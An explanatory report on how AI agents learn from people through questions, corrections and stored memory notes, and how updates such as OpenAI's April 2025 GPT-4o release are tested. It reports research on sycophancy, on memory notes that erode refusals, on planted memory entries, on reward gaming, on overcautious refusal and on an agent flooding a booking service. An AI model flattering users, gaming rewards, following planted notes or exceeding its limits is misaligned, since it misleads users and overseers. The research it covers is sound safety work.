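When an agent can ask only a few questions, it should favour those whose answers could change what it does, especially where a mistake would be serious. In active preference learning, the agent chooses comparisons whose answers will tell it most about what the person wants. If it considers two answers equally likely, learning which is right gives it one bit of information. If it is already 95% sure of one, it gains 0.29 bits on average. But an informative answer is still useless if the agent can't act on it, as when it asks whether a traveller prefers a window seat on a bus without reserved seats.

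Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, describes methods for a system to request human input when it predicts that its learning will generalise badly. His group also reduced how often a supervisor has to switch between tasks, so that one person can manage a fleet of robots.

An agent can also learn more from each answer by asking for the reason. *How to train your agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) presents JPAL-HA, a model that learns from people's preferences and their justifications while limiting the "bother cost" of repeated questions. In experiments with simulated users and with people, JPAL-HA made learning significantly safer without adding interactions. Suppose someone prefers route B to route A for a delivery robot. That answer only ranks the two routes, but if the person adds that A passes the top of a staircase,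 the robot can avoid every route that does.

### Questions before and corrections after

An agent can learn from people both before and after it acts. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of learning, separately and together. Its agent keeps notes on each user's preferences. If an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks the user before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it revises the notes.

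They tested it with 40 simulated users on household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and with 20 on online shopping. The agent learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, original tastes | Household, changed tastes | Shopping, original tastes | Shopping, changed tastes |
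|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. It had noted that Kate liked Coke, so it saw no ambiguity, stopped asking and kept bringing her Coke when she now wanted something else. The cost rule misses this kind of mistake because the agent sees no reason to doubt its notes. One remedy is to ask again occasionally even when the notes seem clear, much as HeartSteps keeps sending some prompts that look useless.

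Questions helped mainly by preventing mistakes early on. In tests after learning, adding them to corrections raised the scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of feedback address different errors. When a user's preferences change, mistakes can keep accumulating without corrections, but an immediate correction limits them to about one per change. Questions address ambiguity, since without them mistakes grow with the number of ambiguous tasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are ambiguous and the user's preferences change five times. If the agent asks two well-chosen questions with three answers each before every ambiguous task, its chance of error on each of those tasks falls to at most one in nine. It then asks 400 questions and makes about 27 mistakes in all.

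The study's simulated users always noticed and corrected mistakes, but a real person given a Coke by mistake might drink it without correcting the agent. The study also weighted all mistakes equally. If a mistake cannot be undone, a correction only helps the next time, so even an agent that learns well from corrections has to ask before taking irreversible actions.

### How well agents judged when to ask in 2026

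Current language agents often fail to ask when they should. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who sometimes leave out part of what they want. On tasks that involve finding information, where most omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other models asked in more than 5%.

The questions were often poor, too. Of the 609 the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In comparisons between runs of the same task, asking raised the score for four models and lowered it for five. Part of the problem was the simulated user, whose answers contradicted the task 9% of the time. Runs with such an answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

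Agents also differ widely in how much they ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex asked 1.0 question per database task and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task and 4.7 per software task. Across both kinds of task, 40% of its questions addressed a real obstacle (precision), and its questions covered 49% of the obstacles (recall). It solved only 24% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each.

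The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of judgement alone, because an agent that asks about everything never misses a vague request. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask useful questions, also measures whether they refrain from asking when a request is clear. The trained agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy.

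Training can improve this judgement if the reward is set well. The Decoder reports on a test of 22 models that work with images and text, some of which kept asking for help until they ran out of steps. The researchers then trained two small models on about 27,000 examples, with a higher reward for a correct answer than for a request for help, and both outperformed all 22. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for a request and 0 for a wrong answer, the model gets more reward on average by asking whenever its chance of being right is below 40%. The developer can therefore build the cost rule into the reward. If the reward for asking is too high, the agent will learn to ask to escape a penalty, as Composer did.

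### When asking stops protecting people

People who get too many questions stop reading them. According to CFA UK's summary of Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. This may be sensible, because experienced users also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users stepping in when something goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it. But people can interrupt only if they see the problem in time, so interruption gives little protection against a command that takes effect at once.

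Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. If the agent asks the user to approve all 200 and the user reads one in ten, the user has a 10% chance of catching it. If a filter approves the 180 that are plainly harmless and the user reads nine in ten of the rest, the chance rises to 90%, as long as the filter didn't approve the dangerous one. Meta's personal agent, Muse, works roughly like this. A separate system, Sentinel, allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that Sentinel lets low-risk tasks through and requests approval before anything consequential. An operator can check whether people still read these requests by occasionally including a test request that they should refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

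The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Shall I book it before the price goes up?" will probably get more approvals than "This ticket is non-refundable. Buy it for $480?" If the agent is rewarded when users approve, training will favour the persuasive version. It is safer for a separate program to write the request from the actual command, showing the recipient, the cost and whether the user can undo it. The agent should also offer a way to reject all its suggestions, as KnowNo does.

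Sometimes nobody is there to answer an agent's question. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on simulated office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively, when a real user might have been away. At the start, an agent should ask any questions it can foresee. If it needs approval later, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but it must treat silence as a refusal, and the operator should not record silence as approval in the training data.

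A supervisor can also be present but overloaded. If 30 robots each ask three one-minute questions an hour, they create 90 minutes of work every hour, and the queue keeps growing. Robots therefore need a safe way to wait, such as stopping away from people.

### Muse Wonder and the case for trying first

Meta raised the threshold for asking the user when it trained Muse Wonder, the model it released in October 2026, and made this persistence a selling point. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Meta trained the model to respond to setbacks, for example when booking a restaurant, by trying alternatives instead of immediately going back to the user (dpa-AFX, 2026). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls this Active Focus, and says that the model also asks for clarification when needed and checks in before important actions. Meta also recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions, according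 to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

There is a good case for letting the agent act without asking. People use an agent so they don't have to deal with every full restaurant and broken web page themselves. If the first search fails, trying another takes none of their time, while a question takes a minute and may go unanswered until the last table is gone. Agents that ask about things the user has already stated also waste people's attention.

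A persistent agent can do harm that neither it nor the user notices. ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* describes an investor who asked Instinct, an agent unrelated to Muse, to get him a table at a popular Manhattan steakhouse. It sent about 200 requests an hour to the booking service Resy, and when new tables were released, it checked for one every 0.4 seconds. Resy's system blocked his account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a meal with his parents. Instinct could have prevented this by checking with him after the first hour. Such behaviour also harms other diners and restaurants. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* reports that Resy has banned bots.

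Each attempt by the steakhouse agent looked harmless, so a rule that weighed the burden of each request separately would never have led it to ask. The agent needs to consider the total burden of its attempts, including the burden on other people. It should also distinguish between repeating a permitted step and changing the task. Looking for the same table on another permitted site is a repeat, but booking a more expensive restaurant or a different evening changes what the user asked for, so the agent should check first.

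Meta evaluates Active Focus with FocusBench, a test that Help Net Security describes as a measure of persistence in changing environments. A high score on such a test doesn't show that an agent stops at the right moment. Operators who train for persistence should add tasks where the right response is to ask or give up. They should also set limits that training cannot change, such as at most three failed attempts, one request a minute and no spending above what the user approved.

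## Agents that learn through stored notes and memories

A user who has told an agent which branch of a restaurant they prefer should not have to say so again next week. Many agents therefore keep notes on preferences, past attempts and procedures, and look them up later. The model's weights stay fixed, but this is still live learning because the notes change what the agent does.

### One note, from writing to reuse

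Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the process with a short formula:

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new request, M(x) is the set of notes the system retrieves for it, and π is the unchanged model. The model reads the request and the notes together and produces the action y.

Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days, and its support agent keeps notes:

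1. A customer's kettle fails on day 40. A supervisor approves a refund as an exception, the customer is delighted, and the system records a success.
2. The agent reduces the conversation to one line: "When a customer reports a broken kettle, offer a refund."
3. Another customer complains about a kettle that is a year old. The note matches, so the system adds it to the prompt.
4. The agent refunds the kettle and the customer thanks it. The system counts another success and ranks the note higher.

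The error occurs at the second step, when the summary leaves out the supervisor and the 30-day limit. It spreads because customers like refunds, so their reactions make the note seem correct. If all the shop's agents share one store of notes and 100 people a week complain about old kettles, a single exception can lead to 100 wrong refunds a week.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

In Tablan and colleagues' experiment with simulated bank customers, the agent could save notes only after a conversation ended, so it could not save a confident mistake it made halfway through.

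An agent told only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but it also needed the correction to record what to do instead.

| Model and feedback | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, with corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
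| Claude Sonnet 5, with corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

The team did not test Claude with verdicts alone. Mistral learned more from corrections than from verdicts alone, but less reliably. After passing a task, it passed again on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with verdicts alone.

Notes also helped models that had not written them. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read Claude's notes, and Claude's rose to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. A harmful note could presumably spread between models in the same way.

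The lessons did not noticeably carry over to new tasks. When the agent first attempted a late task, its store already held lessons from most of the others, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. The verdicts were also always correct, whereas in the shop every happy customer with an old kettle would produce a wrong verdict.

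### How harmless experience weakens caution

Zhao and colleagues tested whether notes from harmless tasks alone could make an agent less safe. Web agents first did ordinary browsing tasks and wrote down how they had done them, then received harmful tasks from two benchmarks, BrowserART and the web part of Agent-SafetyBench. Simulated household agents did harmless chores before receiving harmful instructions from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. At each step, the system retrieved three notes.

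The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent behaved unsafely, without notes and then with them.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
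| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Every figure rose. When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, the unsafe rate climbed early and did not return to its starting level for any model, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

The researchers attribute this to such notes describing how to finish a task and never when to refuse one. They read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some of these notes described an action that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. Others gave a general routine, such as opening something and putting an object inside. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe.

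GPT-4o behaved unsafely in 37% of BrowserART tests without notes and 51% with notes it had gathered as it worked. When the researchers replaced the notes with equally long extra instructions, the figure was 38%, so the longer prompts did not cause the increase.

Part of the effect, however, was an increase in skill. In 18 to 39% of the household cases the researchers read, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. This let it finish a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete, a failure that the original scoring had counted as safe behavior.

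An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found a steeper fall in refusals. It uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. After a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising its strategies, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The 20-point rise in successful attacks compares with a largest rise of 16 points in Zhao and colleagues' results, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on BrowserART with notes it had gathered as it worked.

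Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories by hand to test whether models would copy whatever had worked before. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths because its history showed good results from reassuring people. The histories were designed to elicit this behavior, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

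### Why agents became safer during a session

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave seven open-weight models 400 harmful requests, such as one to commit fraud through a banking tool. Each request came either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. Every model was safer after 20 tasks than at the start, with the share of safe responses rising from 5.7% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 91.8% for the largest Gemma 4 model tested.

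Twenty ordinary tasks made Sun and colleagues' agents 3 to 16 percentage points safer on Agent-SafetyBench. On that benchmark's web tasks, however, notes from ordinary tasks made Zhao and colleagues' agents 2 to 7 points less safe.

The results probably don't conflict, because the two groups gave their agents different records of the past. Sun and colleagues' agents could still see the whole conversation, including what users had asked for, while Zhao and colleagues' agents had short summaries of what had worked.

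Sun and colleagues also tested which side of the conversation improved safety. With Llama 3.3 70B, they kept the users' ordinary requests and replaced the agent's responses with random text, and safety rose from 24% to 80%. When they kept the responses and replaced the requests, it rose only from 24% to 26%. The contrast was smaller in other models, but on average the requests contributed about twice as much as the responses. Stored procedures keep mostly the agent's side, which may be why they don't have the same benefit.

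Neither team tested an agent with both a long session and a full store of notes. An operator can test the combination by running the same safety test four times, with an empty store and with a full one, each at the start of a session and after ten ordinary tasks.

Sun and colleagues recommend that an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users can access it. This takes little effort, and those of their agents that actually did the tasks kept their ability to use tools. But it isn't enough on its own, because the models still behaved unsafely in 8 to 42% of tests after 20 tasks.

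### Borrowed, outdated and planted notes

Agents can apply an accurate note to the wrong person. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could read several users' preferences. In one case, a user's notes recorded a preference for extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent followed the choice of another user, who had ordered the same drink hot. Coding agents likewise adopted other people's naming conventions, even though every entry was labeled with its source and the agents were told to prioritize the current user. Sharing notes can also expose private information. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced privacy leaks to a shared memory store, where a search for one user returned another's entries.

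Preferences also go out of date. Liang and colleagues' agent kept bringing Kate Coke after her preference had changed. An agent can produce false evidence that an old note is still right. For example, an agent that has recorded that someone is vegetarian might ask, "Which vegetarian dish would you like?" If the user picks the risotto, the agent takes this as confirmation. The memory-security survey reports this kind of loop, in which an agent's reply assumes something about a user and the user's answer strengthens the stored profile.

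Planted notes are the most direct danger because, unlike poisoned votes, they take effect without a training run. *AgentCanary* (2026) put misleading entries into agents' memories before giving them ordinary work. Most models followed the entries and rarely checked them as carefully as new outside information, though Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better.

### Keeping the store clean

The shop could have stopped its kettle note at several points:

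1. **Record the source.** The entry should name the conversation it came from, the supervisor who approved the refund and the model that wrote the summary. If the conversation turns out to be misleading, the operator can find and delete every note based on it.
2. **Start with a separate store for each customer.** The exception then affects only the person who received it. A search for anyone else should be unable to return the entry, because a label alone did not stop agents from using other people's preferences.
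3. **Set an expiry date.** If 2% of preferences change each month, about 89% are still right after six months and 78% after a year. When a note expires, the agent should ask the user again. It should never silently drop a warning about something like an allergy.
4. **Review before sharing.** A person compares the proposed rule with the original conversation and the shop's policy, and looks for missing conditions. Here the reviewer would restore the 30-day limit or reject the note.
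5. **Store refusals as well as successes.** The agent should also record that it refused a refund on a year-old kettle, and why.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that tracing and deleting entries takes more work as a store grows, and that old entries can become unreachable because newer ones outrank them. A store therefore needs regular pruning even if nobody attacks it.

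Rules that someone has verified need an expiry date too. Tablan and colleagues' agent was not allowed to weaken a verified rule. If a conversation seemed to contradict one, the agent had to save a separate note about the conflict. This prevents one bad experience from weakening a good rule, but it also keeps an outdated rule in place unless the bank's own documents, which take priority, already contain the change.

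Storing refusals in an agent's memory can make it safer but also make it refuse ordinary tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals to GPT-4o's memory, the refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. But the agent then failed more ordinary tasks because it refused too much. Sun and colleagues saw the same problem when they put examples of refusals into the conversation. Notes that include the limits of each refusal may reduce this problem. For example, if a note says "refused a kettle refund because the kettle was a year old and no supervisor had approved it", the agent can see that the refusal doesn't rule out a refund on day 20. It couldn't tell that from "refused a kettle refund" alone.

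### A safety filter that waits for evidence

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, apply similar caution to a guardrail, a filter that decides whether to allow or refuse an agent's action. What counts as safe depends partly on the workplace. A company may let colleagues share schedules but not a client's insurance details. LiSA leaves the filter's weights alone and gives it rules drawn from users' reports of its mistakes:

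1. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each with a record of the reports behind it.
2. The system looks for similar cases in which the right answers differed, and writes narrow rules for them.
3. It counts how often each broad rule has proved right or wrong, and shows the rule to the filter only if there is enough evidence for it.
4. If no rule applies, the filter decides as it did before.

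The evidence check doesn't use a rule's plain success rate, because one correct case out of one would give a perfect score. Instead, it calculates a level that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. If a rule has s supporting reports and none against it, that level is

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule first takes effect after five reports. A rule with one report against it needs about seven in favour.

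Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks covering privacy and harmful requests. The scores below are for a small Gemini model on cases it had not learned from. Each score reflects both missed dangers and needless refusals, and a perfect score is 1. The broad-rules method is adapted from ReasoningBank, which Zhao and colleagues used for the agents that kept adding notes.

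| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules without an evidence check | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, removing the narrow rules lowered LiSA's score the most, to 0.931. When 20% of the reports were reversed, removing the evidence check had the larger effect, lowering the score to 0.854, no better than the simpler broad rules.

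In the simulation, the filter received a report on every mistake it made, which is more feedback than real users are likely to give. Real users complain when a filter blocks their work, but they may never learn that it let someone's private data through. Their reports would then push the filter towards allowing more.

The threshold of five reports is also weaker than it sounds. A new broad rule starts with credit for every report from that day that has the same correct answer, even if some concern other subjects. Narrow rules need no evidence check, and two conflicting reports are enough to create one. Kim and colleagues reversed reports at random but did not test users who file false reports together. An operator could count only reports on the same subject from different people, and have someone review any rule that allows more than before.

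### Watching the user's screen

Screen-watching agents learn from nearly everything a person does at the computer, so they don't need reports. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a desktop assistant that offers help without being asked. Its Observer component reads screenshots, notes what the user is doing and decides whether to interrupt. The Observer treats an accepted offer as a success and a dismissed one as a mistake.

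If Coco learned only from those reactions, it could avoid mistakes by never offering anything. So it also searches its records for missed chances to help, such as times when the user got stuck or repeated the same operation.

Ten people used Coco for a week. Its score for timing, which combines unwanted offers and missed chances, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten received no suggestions they found helpful on the first day, but all six had received some by the end. The score counts a missed chance only when someone asked for help, so it leaves out cases where people wanted help but didn't ask.

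One of the researchers also examined a week of Coco's learning on their own computer. On the second day, it had learned to offer help whenever "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth day, it offered help when the user was filling in a TODO but stayed silent when they were only reading the document. It probably could not have learned this distinction without watching how the user worked.

More help also meant more interruptions. In a benchmark with four simulated users, the false-alarm rate of the study's model rose from 4.7% to 24.9%. The timing score rose sharply for the two users who welcomed help but hardly changed for the one who wanted help only when stuck.

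To learn such habits, Coco has to see whatever is on the screen, which can include medical results, passwords and messages from other people. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the more an agent observes and keeps, the better it can adapt and the more it can reveal about the person. Their main safeguard is to run the Observer on the user's machine, so raw screenshots never leave it. In the study, they collected only records of accepted offers, rejected offers and requests for help.

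Local processing doesn't remove the risk. The Observer passes its notes to a second agent, which carries out the tasks and can search the whole memory. If an operator runs the second agent on a remote server, whatever it looks up leaves the machine. An employer could also use the records to monitor staff. Shao and colleagues call for informed consent that people can withdraw, and for controls that let them inspect, correct and reset what the agent has learned.

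Those controls help the user but not the colleague whose message appeared on the screen. An operator can reduce the exposure by having the agent watch only programs the user has chosen, leaving out email and chat by default, and deleting screenshots as soon as the Observer has written its notes. Coco would then miss some chances to help, which is a reasonable tradeoff when the user can usually ask for that help instead.

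## Testing an update before people meet it

An operator can delete a bad refund note once someone finds it, but by then the shop has already paid some customers by mistake. Tests before release can catch a bad change earlier if they measure what has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had passed a long series of checks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

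### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the episode. To make an update, the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses and then uses RL with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

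The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company believes the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Stored memories also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

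OpenAI did not give the weights of its rewards, but an invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.50 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.80. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, then:

honest reply's advantage = 0.10·(1 − w) − 0.30·w = 0.10 − 0.40·w

Suppose three separate changes each raise w by 0.1, starting from zero. With any one of them alone, the honest reply stays ahead by 0.06, but with all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.02.

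Testing the changes one at a time would miss this, but OpenAI also tested the combined model:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
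| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing | The release process did not include one |

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for a while. But nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Forced to choose between the testers' doubts and the good scores, OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

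The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. All users had it back by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

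OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This is a doubtful remedy by itself, because the people who received flattering advice in Cheng and colleagues' live chats were also more willing to return. In its second account, OpenAI made firmer promises. It would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, offer some users an optional early version, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

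Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thinks it natural for researchers to trust measurements over a gut feeling, especially since models often seem odd. Both are right, because OpenAI should have listened to its testers, but developers will usually discount a vague doubt when the scores are good unless someone turns that doubt into a test.

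### What outsiders can verify

OpenAI has since published sycophancy results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company had models respond to a fixed set of realistic messages and scored how sycophantic the responses were, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the faster GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

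These are large improvements, but OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader, so sycophancy may have fallen less than the tests measured. OpenAI does not say whether it used a different grader for the tests.

Outside researchers have also found improvements, though their size varies between behaviours. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives models real conversation histories from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and measures what the models write next. GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of its responses and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%, but the share with positive affirmation fell only from 88.6% to 61.7%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both ChatGPT's own interface and the version for developers. GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as intensely as GPT-4o did, while sycophancy fell only by about half. In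 open-ended intellectual conversations, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o.

These comparisons are evidence that later models are less sycophantic. We can't tell from them whether the new release checks are the reason, because the models differ in many other ways. People outside the company also can't find out how often a tester's doubts have stopped a launch.

The promise to block launches is easier to judge when OpenAI publishes a bad result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Such tests now accompany ordinary updates, and in August 2026 the results on one of them got worse.

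According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of unacceptable messages in simulated conversations about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the new one, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because it saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and look into why the simulated and real-user results differed.

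OpenAI had promised to block a launch if a proxy measure looked worrying, even when online results were good, and this case is uncomfortably close to that. But OpenAI knew about the problem and published it, the test uses deliberately difficult cases, and the new model still did better than the one from May, which scored 85.2%. The release may have been reasonable. However, the promise set no threshold for blocking a launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept it.

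The August report also has no section on sycophancy, and its closest measure is of emotional reliance. OpenAI has kept its promise to publish more about incremental updates, but readers can't use this report to check whether the sycophancy of April 2025 is coming back.

### Tests aimed at the reward

The first tests to run are fixed sets of prompts, because they take few resources to run and the operator can repeat them exactly for every version. Cursor tests each new Composer on a fixed set of programming tasks before releasing it. For a model that learns from approval, the operator also needs tests for behaviour that earns approval without helping anyone.

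One way to find behaviors to test for is to list, for each part of the reward, how an agent could increase it by behaving badly. For thumbs-up ratings, the list might include agreeing with false claims, praising weak work, encouraging a rash decision and hiding a failed booking. Each becomes a set of prompts with a written rule for scoring the replies. The operator should write the tests before training starts, so that nobody can choose them to suit the finished model.

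Paired prompts are a good way to test for sycophancy. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a journalist who told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It answered, "I agree with part of that". In a fresh conversation, the journalist claimed the opposite and got "Broadly, yes". Neither reply looks sycophantic alone, but together they suggest that the user's view moved the answer slightly. Five small trials by one journalist can't establish how often this happens. An operator could run 500 such pairs and count how often the model's verdict changes with the user's opinion. The set should also include plainly true claims, since a model that disagrees with everyone would be no better.

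Suppose the old version changes its verdict in 38 of the 500 pairs and the new one in 50. Both change their verdicts in 30 pairs. The useful evidence comes from the pairs where only one does: the new version in 20 and the old one in 8. The McNemar test, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses for some of its comparisons, calculates how often a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. Here the answer is about 3.6% of the time, so most statisticians would call the difference significant.

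With a smaller test, the split might have been 5 against 2. The new version would look worse by the same proportion, but a split at least that uneven occurs 45% of the time by chance. A result of "no significant change" may therefore mean only that the test was too small. OpenAI used this description for a drop on its emotional reliance test in May 2026. Figures it published in August show that acceptable messages fell from 98.7% to 96.5% between those two models, so unacceptable ones rose from 1.3% to 3.5%.

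Difficult prompts can show that a version has got worse, but not how often users will meet the problem. To estimate that, an operator needs a random sample of realistic requests. OpenAI made such estimates before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to its documentation. It found that the estimates could predict whether the true rate of a problem would rise very sharply, although traffic changes over time and OpenAI could not faithfully reproduce every context in which people use the model. For GPT-5.5, it again used real traffic with identifying details removed.

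### Simulated users

Many harms develop over a conversation, and tests that use fixed prompts can miss them because a fixed prompt cannot react to the model's answers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved much alike for the first few turns but very differently in the second half of the conversations, so scoring only the opening replies would have shown little difference between them.

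Operators can test an update by having a second language model play the user. In OpenAI's version, the simulated user responds to what the tested model writes. OpenAI checks every message from the tested model, whereas its standard tests score only the last one. Checking every message would catch a model that encourages a dangerous plan on turn four, even if it recovers in its last message on turn ten.

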